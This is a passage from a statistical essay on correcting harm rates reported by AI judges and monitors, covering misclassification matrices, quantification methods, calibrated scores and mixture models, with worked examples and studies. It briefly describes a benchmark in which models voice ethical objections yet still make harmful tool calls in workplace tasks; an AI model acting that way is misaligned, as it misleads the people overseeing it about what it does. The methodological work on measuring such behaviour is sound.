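Each comparison took 600 labels from one rater, and the reference difference had an interval of about ±5 points, compared with ±17 for the correction based on 48 labels per prompt. If the developer has many more prompts than the experts can label, the developer can subtract the measured gap from the judge's difference on all of them, which is prediction-powered inference applied to pairs. The labelled prompts must be a random sample of the full set. Crayton found that the precision of the scorer's flags on the neutral prompt was 67% on a set enriched with difficult cases, compared with 96% on the balanced sample.

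Fiedler suggests that once a developer has shown that a judge is stable across a set of models, later evaluations of those models can share the validation data. This saves labels when the same models run on new prompts of a similar kind. It doesn't help with new models, which are what developers mostly want the judge for, because their style and failures may be different.

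## Harm taxonomies with several categories

Many judges sort harmful outputs into categories such as self-harm, violence and fraud, and the developer reports a rate for each one. These judges can correctly label an output as harmful but put it in the wrong category, an error that a yes-or-no judge can't make.

If every output belongs to exactly one category, the judge's error rates form a misclassification matrix M. The entry in row a and column b is the probability that the judge gives verdict a to an output whose true category is b.

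| Judge's verdict | Truly harmless | Truly self-harm | Truly violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Self-harm | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Violence | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Each column adds up to 1. If 95% of outputs are harmless, 1% are self-harm and 4% are violence, the judge's share of self-harm verdicts is

0.01 · 0.95 + 0.80 · 0.01 + 0.10 · 0.04 = 2.15%

which is more than twice the true share. Out of every 215 self-harm verdicts, 95 are for harmless outputs and 40 are for violent ones. By the same arithmetic, the judge reports 5.7% violence and 92.15% harmless. In matrix form, the apparent shares are p = Mθ, where θ is now the list of true shares, and the correction is

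θ = M⁻¹p

Lee and colleagues give this extension in an appendix. With two categories it is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Three categories can still be solved by hand. Let s and v be the true shares of self-harm and violence, so that the harmless share is 1 − s − v. The rows for the two harms become

0.0215 = 0.01 + 0.79s + 0.09v

0.0570 = 0.03 + 0.02s + 0.67v

and the solution is s = 1% and v = 4%, the true shares.

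A simpler approach would be to correct the self-harm rate with its own sensitivity and specificity, treating everything else as negative. This is right for the original batch, but the specificity depends on what share of the negatives is violent, because the judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless outputs and 10% of violent ones as self-harm. If violence doubled to 8% and self-harm stayed at 1%, the judge would report 2.51% self-harm. The matrix correction would still give 1%, but the yes-or-no correction with the old specificity would give 1.46%, and the developer would conclude that self-harm had risen by almost half.

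### How an error in one entry spreads

In practice the developer has to estimate the matrix from labelled outputs. The next table shows the corrected shares after changing one entry at a time, with an opposite change in the "none" row so that the column still adds up to 1. The apparent shares are the same as before.

| Entry changed | Corrected self-harm | Corrected violence |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.00% | 4.00% |
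| Harmless outputs called self-harm: 1% → 1.5% | 0.39% | 4.02% |
| Harmless outputs called self-harm: 1% → 2% | −0.22% | 4.04% |
| Violent outputs called self-harm: 10% → 15% | 0.75% | 4.01% |
| Self-harm outputs called self-harm: 80% → 70% | 1.15% | 4.00% |

An error in a column matters in proportion to the true share of that column's category. A half-point error in the harmless column therefore matters more than a ten-point error in the self-harm column, just as specificity matters more than sensitivity for a yes-or-no judge. With 200 labelled harmless outputs, the judge would call two of them self-harm on average, but four or more in about one sample in seven. A count of four would make the corrected share of self-harm negative, even if every other entry were exactly right.

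### Categories that the judge confuses

Inversion is also unstable when two columns of the matrix are nearly equal. Suppose a different judge flags 85% of the outputs in each harm category but barely distinguishes the two categories. It labels 45% of self-harm outputs as self-harm and 40% as violence, and does the reverse for violent outputs. Its false alarm rates are the same as before. On 10,000 outputs with the same true shares, it would give 300 self-harm and 505 violence verdicts, and inverting its matrix would recover the true shares of 1% self-harm and 4% violence. If chance moved 20 verdicts from violence to self-harm, the corrected shares would be 5% self-harm and 0% violence.

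The condition number measures this sensitivity. It is the size of M multiplied by the size of its inverse, where size can mean the largest column total, ignoring minus signs. Each column of M adds up to 1, so the condition number is the largest such total in the inverse. It is about 2 for the judge in the table and 20 for the judge that confuses the two harms. If two columns of M are identical, M has no inverse.

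*Inequalities for Optimization of Classification Algorithms* (2025) applies a theorem by Gershgorin to diagnostic tests. The theorem implies that the judge's confusion matrix has an inverse if the judge is right more than half the time in every category. The paper also points out that the most accurate classification rule generally doesn't give the most precise estimates of each category's share, so a developer who tunes a judge's prompt for accuracy may not get the most precise rates.

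Some taxonomies seem to invite confusion between categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) found that classifiers of very different sizes and designs all failed to separate harmful advice from the harmful act it was about. The paper concludes that the advice category causes the problem, and suggests labeling advice to commit an act as the act itself. It also found errors in both directions between violent and nonviolent crime, but there it recommends clearer instructions to annotators because the distinction is real.

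### Constraints, merging and shrinkage

Clipping negative shares to zero and rescaling the rest is the simplest way to avoid impossible results. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists this among several remedies and itself uses constrained optimisation, which searches only among shares that are possible. The least-squares version minimises

Σₐ (pₐ − Σ_b M_ab · θ_b)²

subject to every θ_b being at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1. *Unified Framework for Quantification* (2016) shows that many methods for estimating class shares are constrained regressions of this kind, and also solves them with other measures of distance.

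In the table row with a self-harm estimate of −0.22%, constrained least squares gives 0% for self-harm and 3.9% for violence, and clipping gives 0% and 4.0%. The true self-harm rate is 1%. Constraints rule out impossible estimates but add no information, and they bias estimates for rare categories upwards on average, as truncation does for a single rate.

The maximum-likelihood fit described earlier extends to a whole matrix and uses more information. If the developer's estimate implies more false alarms than there are self-harm verdicts, the fit lowers its estimates of both the false-alarm rate and the self-harm share. The next section describes expectation maximisation, an algorithm for a related fit.

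Merging categories is often the best remedy. The judge that confuses the two harms can still measure their total. It flags 85% of harmful outputs of either kind and 4% of harmless ones, so its 805 flags give a corrected harm rate of 5%, and moving 20 verdicts between the harms does not change that rate. Merging works less well if the judge detects one harm much better than the other, because the sensitivity for the merged category then depends on the proportions of the two harms.

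Merging also reduces the number of labels needed. A matrix for k categories has k(k − 1) free entries, which is 6 for three categories and 380 for twenty. If 1% of outputs fall in the self-harm category, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten examples for estimating the whole self-harm column.

Shrinkage combines a few labels with a prior guess about the column. Suppose experts label ten self-harm outputs, and the judge calls six of them self-harm, three violence and one harmless. An older validation study put the probabilities of these verdicts at 80%, 5% and 15%. If the developer gives the older study the weight of ten labels, the estimates become 70%, 17.5% and 12.5%. *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* (Fiksel, Datta and colleagues, 2020) uses priors of this kind and estimates the matrix and the shares together. It also allows shrinkage towards a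 perfect classifier, which keeps the estimate near the raw shares when labels are scarce. That is risky for rare harms. If it halved the estimated false-alarm rates in the three-category example, the corrected harm rate would rise from 5% to 7.4%.

### Causes of death in Mozambique

The most complete real use of a published matrix comes from verbal autopsy, in which an interviewer asks the family of someone who died without a medical diagnosis about symptoms, and an algorithm assigns a cause. Fiksel, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Verbal Autopsy Misclassification Bias in Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates*, corrected the results for 1,589 child deaths and 632 newborn deaths in Mozambique. They estimated the misclassification matrices from deaths in seven countries, including 394 child deaths, for which doctors also had tissue samples.

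The algorithms made far more errors than a good AI judge. InSilicoVA, for example, assigned only 44% of malaria deaths to malaria and 23% to pneumonia. The researchers started with more than 30 causes, which would have meant estimating about 900 rates, so they merged them into seven causes for children and five for newborns. They warn that solving the equations directly can give shares outside 0–100%, so they used a Bayesian model. The table shows their results from two algorithms combined.

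| Cause | Raw share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria (children) | 14% | 27% | 19% to 33% |
| Pneumonia (children) | 19% | under 10% | 5% to 12% |
| Infection (newborns) | 49% | 62% | 54% to 69% |
| Prematurity (newborns) | 23% | 8% | 6% to 12% |

The study can't check these figures directly because nobody knows the true shares in Mozambique. It shows that the corrected shares fit the combined data better than the raw ones, which is weaker evidence than a direct check. The tissue-based diagnoses also agree with full autopsies only about 75% of the time, and the intervals don't account for this.

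Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms*, repeated the analysis with more data and a separate matrix for each country. The three algorithms recognised only 12% to 22% of newborn deaths from sepsis, meningitis and other infections. The correction raised the estimated share of newborn deaths due to these infections from 26% to 58%, with an interval of 47% to 68%. Even with such low sensitivity, a correction this large is possible in principle if the errors for each cause follow a distinct pattern. But it depends heavily on the matrix, and one algorithm's sensitivity for these infections ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya.

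To estimate so many matrices from few deaths, Pramanik and colleagues start from a simple model. Each cause has an "intrinsic accuracy", the chance that the algorithm recognises it by design. Otherwise, the algorithm picks a cause according to its "pull", a tendency to over- or underpredict certain causes whatever the true cause. For six causes, this takes 11 numbers instead of 30. The estimates can depart from this simple pattern where there is enough data to justify it. An AI judge that favours one category when a case is unclear might fit the same model.

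Pramanik and colleagues did not correct the "other" category because it covered different causes in the algorithms' results than in the reference diagnoses. Developers who include an "other harm" category should check for the same problem.

### Outputs with more than one harm

Everything above assumes exclusive categories, but a response can describe both self-harm and violence. Annotators for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, could apply several harm categories to one example. In a multi-label taxonomy like this, each harm has its own 2×2 table, so the developer can apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each rate separately, and the rates needn't add up to 100%.

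*Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) corrected the rate for each type separately in this way, using 2,977 police incident logs. The share of incidents with signs of substance misuse fell from 12.8% to 5.0%, and the share with signs of alcohol dependence fell from 11.9% to 8.2%, making signs of alcohol dependence the more common of the two.

Errors can still be correlated across categories when each category is corrected separately. Violent responses may be more likely to trigger false alarms for self-harm, so the specificity for self-harm would fall as violent responses become more common, as in the exclusive case. The developer can estimate that specificity separately for outputs with and without other harms. Treating every combination of harms as its own category would account for all these dependencies, but ten harms would require 1,024 categories. *Multi-Label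 Quantification* (2022) treats multi-label counting as a separate problem and explores ways to use the dependence between classes.

The rates also can't be added to get a total. If 4% of outputs contain violence, 1% contain self-harm and 0.6% contain both, then 4.4% contain at least one of them, not 5%. To report a total, a developer should count the outputs with at least one flag and correct that count with the sensitivity and specificity of the combined flag. A developer who bootstraps an interval for a total or a difference should resample whole outputs with all their labels, to preserve the correlation between errors.

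If two of three annotators choose violence and the third chooses self-harm, the method of Fiksel, Datta and colleagues can count the output as two thirds violence and one third self-harm. *Multi-Cause Calibration of Verbal Autopsy–Based Cause-Specific Mortality Estimates* does this for deaths with more than one probable cause. These weights make sense when it is unclear which category applies, but if a response clearly contains both harms, they would count each as only half an output.

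### Severity grades

The categories of a severity scale are exclusive and ordered, and a judge is more likely to be wrong by one grade than by four. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoids the extremes of a six-grade scale for conference papers. Each run had 1,000 judged items and 200 labelled ones, and the table gives averages over ten runs.

| Grade | True count | Judge's count | Corrected count |
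|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 |
| 2 Reject | 150 | 127.1 | 149.9 |
| 3 Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 |
| 4 Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 |
| 5 Accept | 200 | 156.5 | 195.0 |
| 6 Strong accept | 50 | 43.2 | 57.0 |

The judge's mean grade is 3.55, the same as the true mean, so a developer who published only the average would not see that the judge puts 20% of papers in the top two grades when the true share is 25%. On a scale of harm, the top grades are usually the most important.

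The correction removes most of the bias, but its random error is large. The published standard errors are for an average of ten runs, and they imply that the corrected count for "weak reject" varies by about 37 papers from one run to the next. The judge's uncorrected count is about 22 papers too high and varies by 11, so in a single run it would usually be closer to the truth. For "weak accept" and "accept", the correction is clearly better.

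Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare grades or, if the grades are ordered, assuming a banded matrix, in which errors of more than a grade or two have zero probability. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) instead penalizes implausibly jagged distributions. That seems less suitable for harms, because nearly all outputs have grade 0 and the steep drop to grade 1 is real.

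Developers can also reduce the scale to a yes-or-no question, as OpenAI did when it counted turns at level 3 or above. The Rogan–Gladen correction then applies, but the specificity depends on the mix of levels below the cutoff. A monitor is more likely to mistake level 2 than level 0 for level 3, so a model with more borderline behaviour would get more false alarms.

Giving a long transcript the grade of its highest-graded segment adds another source of false alarms. The police study divided long logs into segments and gave each incident the highest evidence level found in any of them. If a judge wrongly gives a high grade to 1% of segments, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly give a high grade to almost 10% of ten-segment transcripts. The developer therefore needs to validate the judge on whole transcripts.

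### Published matrices for AI judges

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have published a full misclassification matrix for an AI judge on a harm taxonomy and used it to correct the reported shares. Lee and colleagues' example uses simulated data. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, reports kappas of 0.61 to 0.71 between its judge and human annotators for six categories of harmful prompt, but a misclassification matrix can't be calculated from these kappas.

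Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, come closer. Three language models sorted 6,639 security incidents into 20 categories of risk, and the researchers corrected each category's count for precision and recall. The basic relation is

true count = judge's count · precision / recall

This correction needs no matrix, but like others that rely on predictive values, it depends on the mix of incidents staying the same. Precision ranged from 93% to 13% and was lowest for attacks on vector databases and embeddings, which the models often confused with data poisoning. Low precision should lower a count, and only low recall can raise it, although Lambros and Wilson write that categories with low precision get large upward corrections. The researchers did not measure recall on incidents from news reports for 16 of the 20 categories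 and assumed it was about 1%. Taken at face value, that assumption multiplies a count by about 100.

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models carry out unethical workplace requests using software tools. Its judge, o4-mini, sorts responses into four outcomes instead of types of harm. One outcome is a "say-do gap", where the model objects in words but makes the harmful tool call anyway. One of the researchers labelled 83 responses, and the paper includes a matrix comparing those labels with the judge's. Only two thirds of the judge's say-do verdicts matched the researcher's labels.

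The researchers used the judge's verdicts to choose which 83 responses to label, so a reader would need Begg and Greenes's method to turn the table into a misclassification matrix. Even then, the reader would have to estimate 12 free entries from 83 labels. All 83 responses were in Portuguese, while the paper compares harm rates across five languages, so the matrix couldn't show whether the judge's errors explain part of the differences between languages.

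## Quantification learning

Machine learning has its own literature on estimating shares from imperfect verdicts, called quantification learning. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (2018) defines the task as estimating how common each class is in a set of unlabelled items, where the goal is usually not to label the individual items. *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts* (2020) credits George Forman with introducing the task in 2005, 27 years after Rogan and Gladen's paper. Forman's basic correction is the same as theirs, but the field has since added other methods and tested them on a large scale.

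### Why good verdicts can give a bad count

Suppose a judge reviews 100 outputs, each with a 30% chance of being harmful. The best verdict on each is "harmless", which is right 70% of the time. But a judge that gives this verdict every time counts no harmful outputs, when the best estimate is 30. A much less accurate judge can get the total right if it wrongly flags as many outputs as it misses, as *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) illustrates.

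The best verdict in a doubtful case also depends on how common harm was in the data used to train or tune the judge. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) argues that raw counts become less accurate as class shares move away from those in the training data.

*Does quantification without adjustments work?* examines a suggestion that raw counts might need no correction if researchers train the classifier specifically for counting. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) compared 24 methods and found that classifiers optimised for counting did worse on average. A likely reason is that errors that cancel at one true rate don't cancel at another, as with judge A earlier.

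### Adjusted count

Quantification researchers call the raw rate "classify and count". Forman's adjusted count is

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the sensitivity and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 − Sp. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction in other symbols.

In quantification, researchers usually have to use the same labelled data to train the classifier and to measure its error rates. Schumacher and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, in which the researcher trains on nine tenths of the data, tests on the remaining tenth and repeats with a different tenth until every item has been used for testing. A developer with a ready-made AI judge can use every label for validation. But if the developer has rewritten the judge's prompt to fix its mistakes on those labels, the error rates measured on them will be too low, and the developer needs fresh labels.

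### Moving the threshold

Many classifiers give each item a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which an item counts as positive. When positives are rare, the threshold with the most accurate verdicts may miss most of them, which leaves a small denominator in the correction. Forman proposed choosing a different threshold for counting:

- *Max* uses the threshold with the largest J.
- *X* uses the threshold at which the false-alarm rate equals the miss rate.
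- *T50* uses the threshold at which sensitivity is about 50%.
- *Median Sweep* corrects the rate at many thresholds and takes the median.

Suppose the judge in the running example gives scores, and the scores of harmful and harmless outputs follow normal curves of equal width. Max and X then give the same threshold. The table gives the standard error of the corrected rate, in percentage points, with 10,000 verdicts, 200 outputs labelled harmless and 100 labelled harmful.

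| Threshold | Se | Sp | J | True rate 1.3% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max and X | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.83 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Original | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| T50 | 0.50 | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 5.1 |

Max is the worst choice for a rare harm, despite having the largest denominator, because it flags 9% of harmless outputs. T50 misses half of the harmful outputs but still halves the original standard error. When harm is common, the ranking reverses. The figure of 0.8 makes T50 look slightly better than it is. In about half of all validation samples, the judge would flag none of the 200 harmless outputs, so the correction would subtract nothing and give a rate of about 1.9%.

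Suppose the judge wrongly flags 15, 5 and 1 of the 200 harmless outputs at these three thresholds. The corrected rates are 2.7%, 1.9% and 0.9%, so the Median Sweep estimate is their median, 1.9%. Taking the median protects against one bad threshold, but an unlucky set of labels affects all three. Schumacher and colleagues followed Forman in leaving out thresholds with a J below 0.25.

### The Saerens method

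In 2002, Marco Saerens and colleagues published a different approach, mainly to adjust a classifier's probabilities to data with a different mix of classes. It also estimates the class shares as a by-product. The method uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating each item's class and estimating the overall shares. In the running example, suppose the developer measured the judge on a bank in which half the outputs were harmful.

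1. Start with each output's probability of being harmful according to the bank. This is 0.80/0.83, or 96%, for flagged outputs and 0.20/1.17, or 17%, for passed ones.
2. Average these probabilities over the batch. With 400 flagged outputs and 9,600 passed ones, the first estimate of θ is 20.3%.
3. Adjust the probabilities to this estimate. Multiply each output's original odds by [θ/(1 − θ)] / [π/(1 − π)], where π is the harmful share in the bank. The multiplier is 0.254, so the odds for flagged outputs fall from 26.7 to 6.8 (87%) and those for passed outputs from 0.206 to 0.052 (5%).
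4. Average again, which gives 8.3%. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimate stops changing.

The next three rounds give 4.6%, 3.2% and 2.5%, and the estimate settles at 1.3%. The first average comes from the mistake described earlier, applying a bank's predictive values to ordinary traffic. Each round then moves the predictive values closer to the right ones for the batch. Convergence is slow here, so a developer who stopped once a round changed the estimate by less than 0.1 points would report 1.6%. Schumacher and colleagues continued until the change was below one in a million.

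If the judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, the method always gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, or 0% or 100% if that estimate falls outside that range. It also treats the judge's error rates as known, so it has the same problems when those rates are estimated from few labels. It can do better only if each output has its own probability and those probabilities are accurate for the labelled data.

### Testing methods on artificial shares

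To test these methods, researchers take a fully labelled data set and draw subsets with a chosen share of positives. Schumacher and colleagues did this with 40 data sets on subjects such as spam, wine quality and credit card defaults. For yes-or-no tasks, they trained on six shares of positives from 5% to 90% and tested on twelve from 0% to 90%. They divided the data in four ways and drew each combination ten times at random, for a total of 2,880 draws per data set. They ran the algorithms more than five million times in all, including tasks with several classes and a second round with tuned classifiers.

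No method was best on every task. On yes-or-no tasks, Median Sweep and DyS, which compares whole distributions of scores, were among the best on average. Tuning the underlying classifier made little difference. On tasks with three to five classes, all methods did worse, and the best group included the Saerens method and a version of matrix inversion that uses probabilities. Estimating each class separately with a yes-or-no method and rescaling the results to sum to 100% was not competitive, even with Median Sweep or DyS.

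LeQua, a series of public competitions, gives teams the same data and compares their estimates. The first edition, in 2022, had yes-or-no tasks and tasks with several classes. The second, in 2024, added a task with ordered classes and used Amazon product reviews, according to *Ensemble Learning to Quantify*, a paper by one of the teams.

The rankings by Schumacher and colleagues are only a rough guide for a developer who counts rare harms. Just three of their twelve test shares were 5% or lower, so the averages mostly reflect common classes. The threshold table shows that a choice that works well when half the outputs are harmful can be the worst when 1.3% are.

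The tests also guarantee label shift, because researchers draw positives and negatives from the same pool and change only the proportions. Sensitivity and specificity therefore stay the same apart from chance. Real traffic can change in other ways, such as covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance that a given input leads to a positive stays the same. LeQua 2024 included one task with covariate shift and three with label shift.

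Suppose 20% of a developer's traffic is about computer security and the rest is ordinary chat. The harm rate is 4.5% on security questions and 0.5% on chat. The judge catches 80% of harmful outputs on both, but it wrongly flags 11% of harmless security answers and 1% of harmless chat. Overall, the harm rate is 1.3% and the false-alarm rate is 2.9%, close to the rates in the running example.

If security questions grow to 40% of traffic, the true harm rate rises to 2.1%. The judge flags 6.5% of outputs, and adjusted count with the old error rates gives 4.6%, more than twice the true rate. The old predictive values give 2.0%, close to the true rate, because the judge's flags are right about equally often on both topics (26% and 29%). If the developer corrected each topic separately, as Lee and colleagues suggest doing for short and long responses, adjusted count would be right for any mix of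 the two.

### Authoritarian answers

*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) applied adjusted count to AI judges in a benchmark of how often 17 language models express authoritarian attitudes, such as support for harsh punishment or unquestioning obedience.

In one part of the benchmark, the models responded freely to statements from 15 questionnaires, and three AI judges rated each response. A response counted as authoritarian only if all three rated it that way. To measure the judges' accuracy, two of the researchers labelled 200 responses, half of which an earlier judge had flagged, and reweighted the sample to match the full set.

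Requiring all three judges to agree works like a strict threshold. The individual judges had sensitivities of 0.47 to 0.61 and false-alarm rates of 7% to 12%, while the combined judge had a sensitivity of 0.38 and a false-alarm rate of 3%. Its J is therefore only 0.35, and the correction multiplies differences between models by almost three.

Einwiller and colleagues published only the corrected rates, but their error rates allow a rough calculation of the raw ones.

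| Model | Approximate raw rate | Corrected rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 8% | 15.1% | 3.9% to 33.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11% | 22.5% | 11.4% to 46.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 52.4% | 34.4% to 100% |
| GigaChat | 31% | 79.0% | 51.6% to 100% |

The researchers computed the intervals with a joint bootstrap. They resampled each model's ten responses to every statement and, at the same time, resampled the labelled responses to re-estimate the judge's error rates. Most of the intervals' width probably comes from the labels.

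The strict rule may not have been the best choice for rates this high. For example, with 150 non-authoritarian and 50 authoritarian labels and a true rate of 50%, the variance formula gives a standard error of 10 points for the combined judge and 7.5 for Falcon H1R alone, the judge with the highest J. At a true rate of 15%, the combined judge has a slightly lower standard error. But the researchers also wanted judges from different regions to agree, to limit any one judge's cultural bias.

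In another part, the models responded to 1,000 realistic writing requests about political issues, and a version of Gemma 4 that the researchers had fine-tuned judged the responses. The judge had a sensitivity of 0.58 and a false-alarm rate that rounds to zero, so the correction multiplied the raw rates by about 1.7. Grok's rate, the highest among the finished models, rose from roughly 4.5% to 7.7%, with an interval of 4.8% to 14.1%.

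The lowest rates are less reliable. The researchers labelled 296 responses and used 80% of them for fine-tuning, which left about 59 for measuring accuracy. An earlier judge had passed only about 16 of those, although passed responses make up most of the total. A false-alarm rate of 0.5% on passed responses would usually produce no errors among 16, so the bootstrap would not reflect it. Yet if a model had a corrected rate of 1%, its raw rate would be about 0.6%, and these false alarms could account for most of its flags.

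The benchmark also uses one set of error rates for all 17 models, so its comparisons may have the bias from shared validation data described earlier.

### What each field has tested

Quantification researchers have mostly tested point estimates. Schumacher and colleagues scored how far each method's estimate was from the true share, not how often an interval contained it. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* says that the field has paid much more attention to new methods than to how to measure their accuracy. The choice of accuracy measure matters for rare harms, because a one-point overestimate is trivial when the true rate is 50% but makes the reported rate double the true rate when the true rate is 1%.

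Epidemiologists have worked on confidence intervals for much longer than quantification researchers, but they have mostly tested them in simulations that assume the correction's model is right. They have done less to compare many estimators on real data with known shares. Work on AI judges now borrows from both fields. Lee and colleagues cite Forman but take their interval from Lang and Reiczigel, while Einwiller and colleagues add a bootstrap to Forman's estimator.

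Neither field's large tests cover rates as low as some developers report. The lowest share above zero in the comparison of 24 methods was 1%, and the lowest true rate in Hársfalvi's interval simulations was 0.5%. OpenAI's monitor, for example, flagged 0.063% of Astra's turns.

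## Using the judge's scores instead of its verdicts

Many judges give each output a score, such as a probability of harm or a number of rubric points, and the developer chooses a threshold to turn it into a verdict. The corrections so far use only the verdict. The scores can add information about the true rate, but only if some property of the scores is the same for the labelled outputs and the new ones.

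### What a threshold discards

Suppose the judge in the running example scores outputs from 0 to 100 and flags those that score at least 50. The table compares the original 10,000 outputs with a second batch that has the same number of flagged outputs, but with higher scores. The chance of harm within each band of scores is the same in both batches.

| Score | Chance of harm | Original batch | Harmful | Second batch | Harmful |
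|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | 0.27% | 9,600 | 26 | 9,600 | 26 |
| 50–89 | 8% | 300 | 24 | 100 | 8 |
| 90–100 | 80% | 100 | 80 | 300 | 240 |
| All | | 10,000 | 130 | 10,000 | 274 |

The judge flags 4% of items in both batches, so any correction that uses only its verdicts and the old error rates estimates a true rate of 1.3% for both. The true rate in the second batch is 2.7%. The judge's sensitivity has changed to 0.91 and its specificity to 0.98 in that batch, which can't be seen from the flag rate. Wu and Resnick (2024) warn in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that a threshold treats an item just above it as if it were as likely to be positive as the highest-scoring item.

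### Averaging calibrated scores

If the chance of harm at each score is stable, the developer can estimate it from labelled outputs and average it over the new batch:

θ = (1/n) · Σᵢ g(sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the score of output i and g(s) is the chance that an output with score s is harmful. With only two possible scores, the formula is the same as the correction by predictive values. In the second batch, the formula gives 0.03 · 0.80 + 0.01 · 0.08 + 0.96 · 0.0027, or 2.7%, which matches the true rate.

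There are several ways to estimate g. The developer can divide the scores into bands, as in the table, and use the share of harmful outputs in each. Logistic regression, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b·s))

A logistic curve fitted to the judge's scores has only two parameters, so it needs few labels, but it is biased if the true curve has another shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It sorts the labelled outputs by score, treats each one as a group, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the larger share of harmful outputs.

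The scores can also guide which outputs to label. Wu and Resnick simulated data sets of 20,000 items and labelled up to 200 from each of ten bands of scores. Oversampling the rare high scores doesn't bias g, because the labelled items in each band are still a random sample of that band. In two simulations with a true rate of 20%, the calibrated averages were 20.4% and 19.7%, while averaging the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave 39.7% and 35.4%.

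The low scores are still a problem for rare harms. In the running example, a fifth of the harmful outputs score below 50. If the experts label 400 low-scoring outputs and find no harm, isotonic regression will probably set g to zero for all 9,600 low-scoring outputs, and the estimate will leave out 26 harmful ones.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that the most precise estimator for a random validation sample uses the calibration function g, which is the expected label given the judge's output. Ordinary PPI uses the raw score instead of g, and tuned PPI uses the score multiplied by a constant. For yes-or-no verdicts, tuned PPI is as precise as the best estimator, but for scores it can be less precise if g isn't a straight line.

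Researchers have used calibrated averages in practice. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) used one alongside adjusted count to estimate how many summaries by crowd workers were synthetic. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026) describe a media platform where measuring the prevalence of content categories daily with a language model is accurate but impractical. They use a cheaper classifier's scores instead. They check the results against the language model's, so the check can't detect errors in the language model's own labels.

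### Fitting a mixture

The other approach assumes that harmful outputs have the same distribution of scores in the new batch as in the labelled data, and that harmless outputs do too. Write f₁(s) for the share of harmful outputs with score s and f₀(s) for the share of harmless ones. The scores in the new batch should then follow

f(s) = θ · f₁(s) + (1 − θ) · f₀(s)

The developer estimates f₁ and f₀ from labels and looks for the θ that fits the observed scores best, for example by maximising

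Σᵢ log[θ · f₁(sᵢ) + (1 − θ) · f₀(sᵢ)]

With two possible scores, this gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, limited to between 0% and 100%. If its probabilities are well calibrated, the Saerens method maximises the same expression, and *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) cites evidence that it then does better than inverting the misclassification matrix.

With three or more possible scores, the developer can also check, without new labels, the assumption that the score distributions of harmful and harmless outputs have stayed the same. In the original batch, 2.8% of the harmless outputs and 18% of the harmful ones score between 50 and 89, so any mixture of the two must put at least 2.8% of outputs in that band. The second batch has only 1% there. No value of θ fits, so the developer knows that the score distributions have changed, which the count of 400 flags would not have revealed.

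### Cutoff-free estimates in serology

Epidemiologists have used mixture models for antibody tests, which measure a concentration that laboratories usually convert to positive or negative with a cutoff. Bouman, Riou and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the cumulative incidence of SARS-CoV-2 with imperfect serological tests*, simulated surveys of 10,000 people in which 1%, 4% or 8% had been infected, with 5,000 known cases and 5,000 known negatives for validation. The Rogan–Gladen estimates were unbiased, but at low infection rates or with weak tests they varied more than the mixture estimates and sometimes fell below zero. Estimates from a Bayesian correction that also used a cutoff were slightly too high in those conditions and had wider intervals than the mixture estimates.

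How much an AI judge's scores improve the estimate depends on how scarce labels are. Suppose the scores follow the two normal curves behind the earlier table of thresholds. If the developer knew both curves exactly, the mixture estimate from 10,000 scores would have a standard error of 0.18 percentage points at a true rate of 1.3%, compared with 0.25 for the corrected flag rate. Running the judge on about twice as many outputs would give the same improvement. If the developer instead estimates the curves from 200 harmless and 100 harmful labels, the large-sample standard errors are about 0.7 points for the mixture estimate and 1.6 for the corrected flag rate.

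But the strict T50 threshold achieved 0.8 points on the same judge, so most of the improvement doesn't require fitting a mixture. The figure of 0.7 is also optimistic, because 200 harmless outputs include very few with high scores, and those are the ones the developer could mistake for harmful ones.

Bouman and colleagues found that the test's accuracy limits what a larger survey can achieve. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. They counted an estimate as good if it was within 25% of the true rate and passed a check on its standard error. At an infection rate of 8%, a test with an AUC of 0.975 needed about 1,000 people for a 90% chance of a good estimate. A test with an AUC of 0.9 needed 3,000, and with a lower AUC even 10,000 were not enough. The running example's judge would have an AUC of about 0.97 with the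 normal curves, but its target rate of 1.3% is much harder to estimate to within 25% than a rate of 8%.

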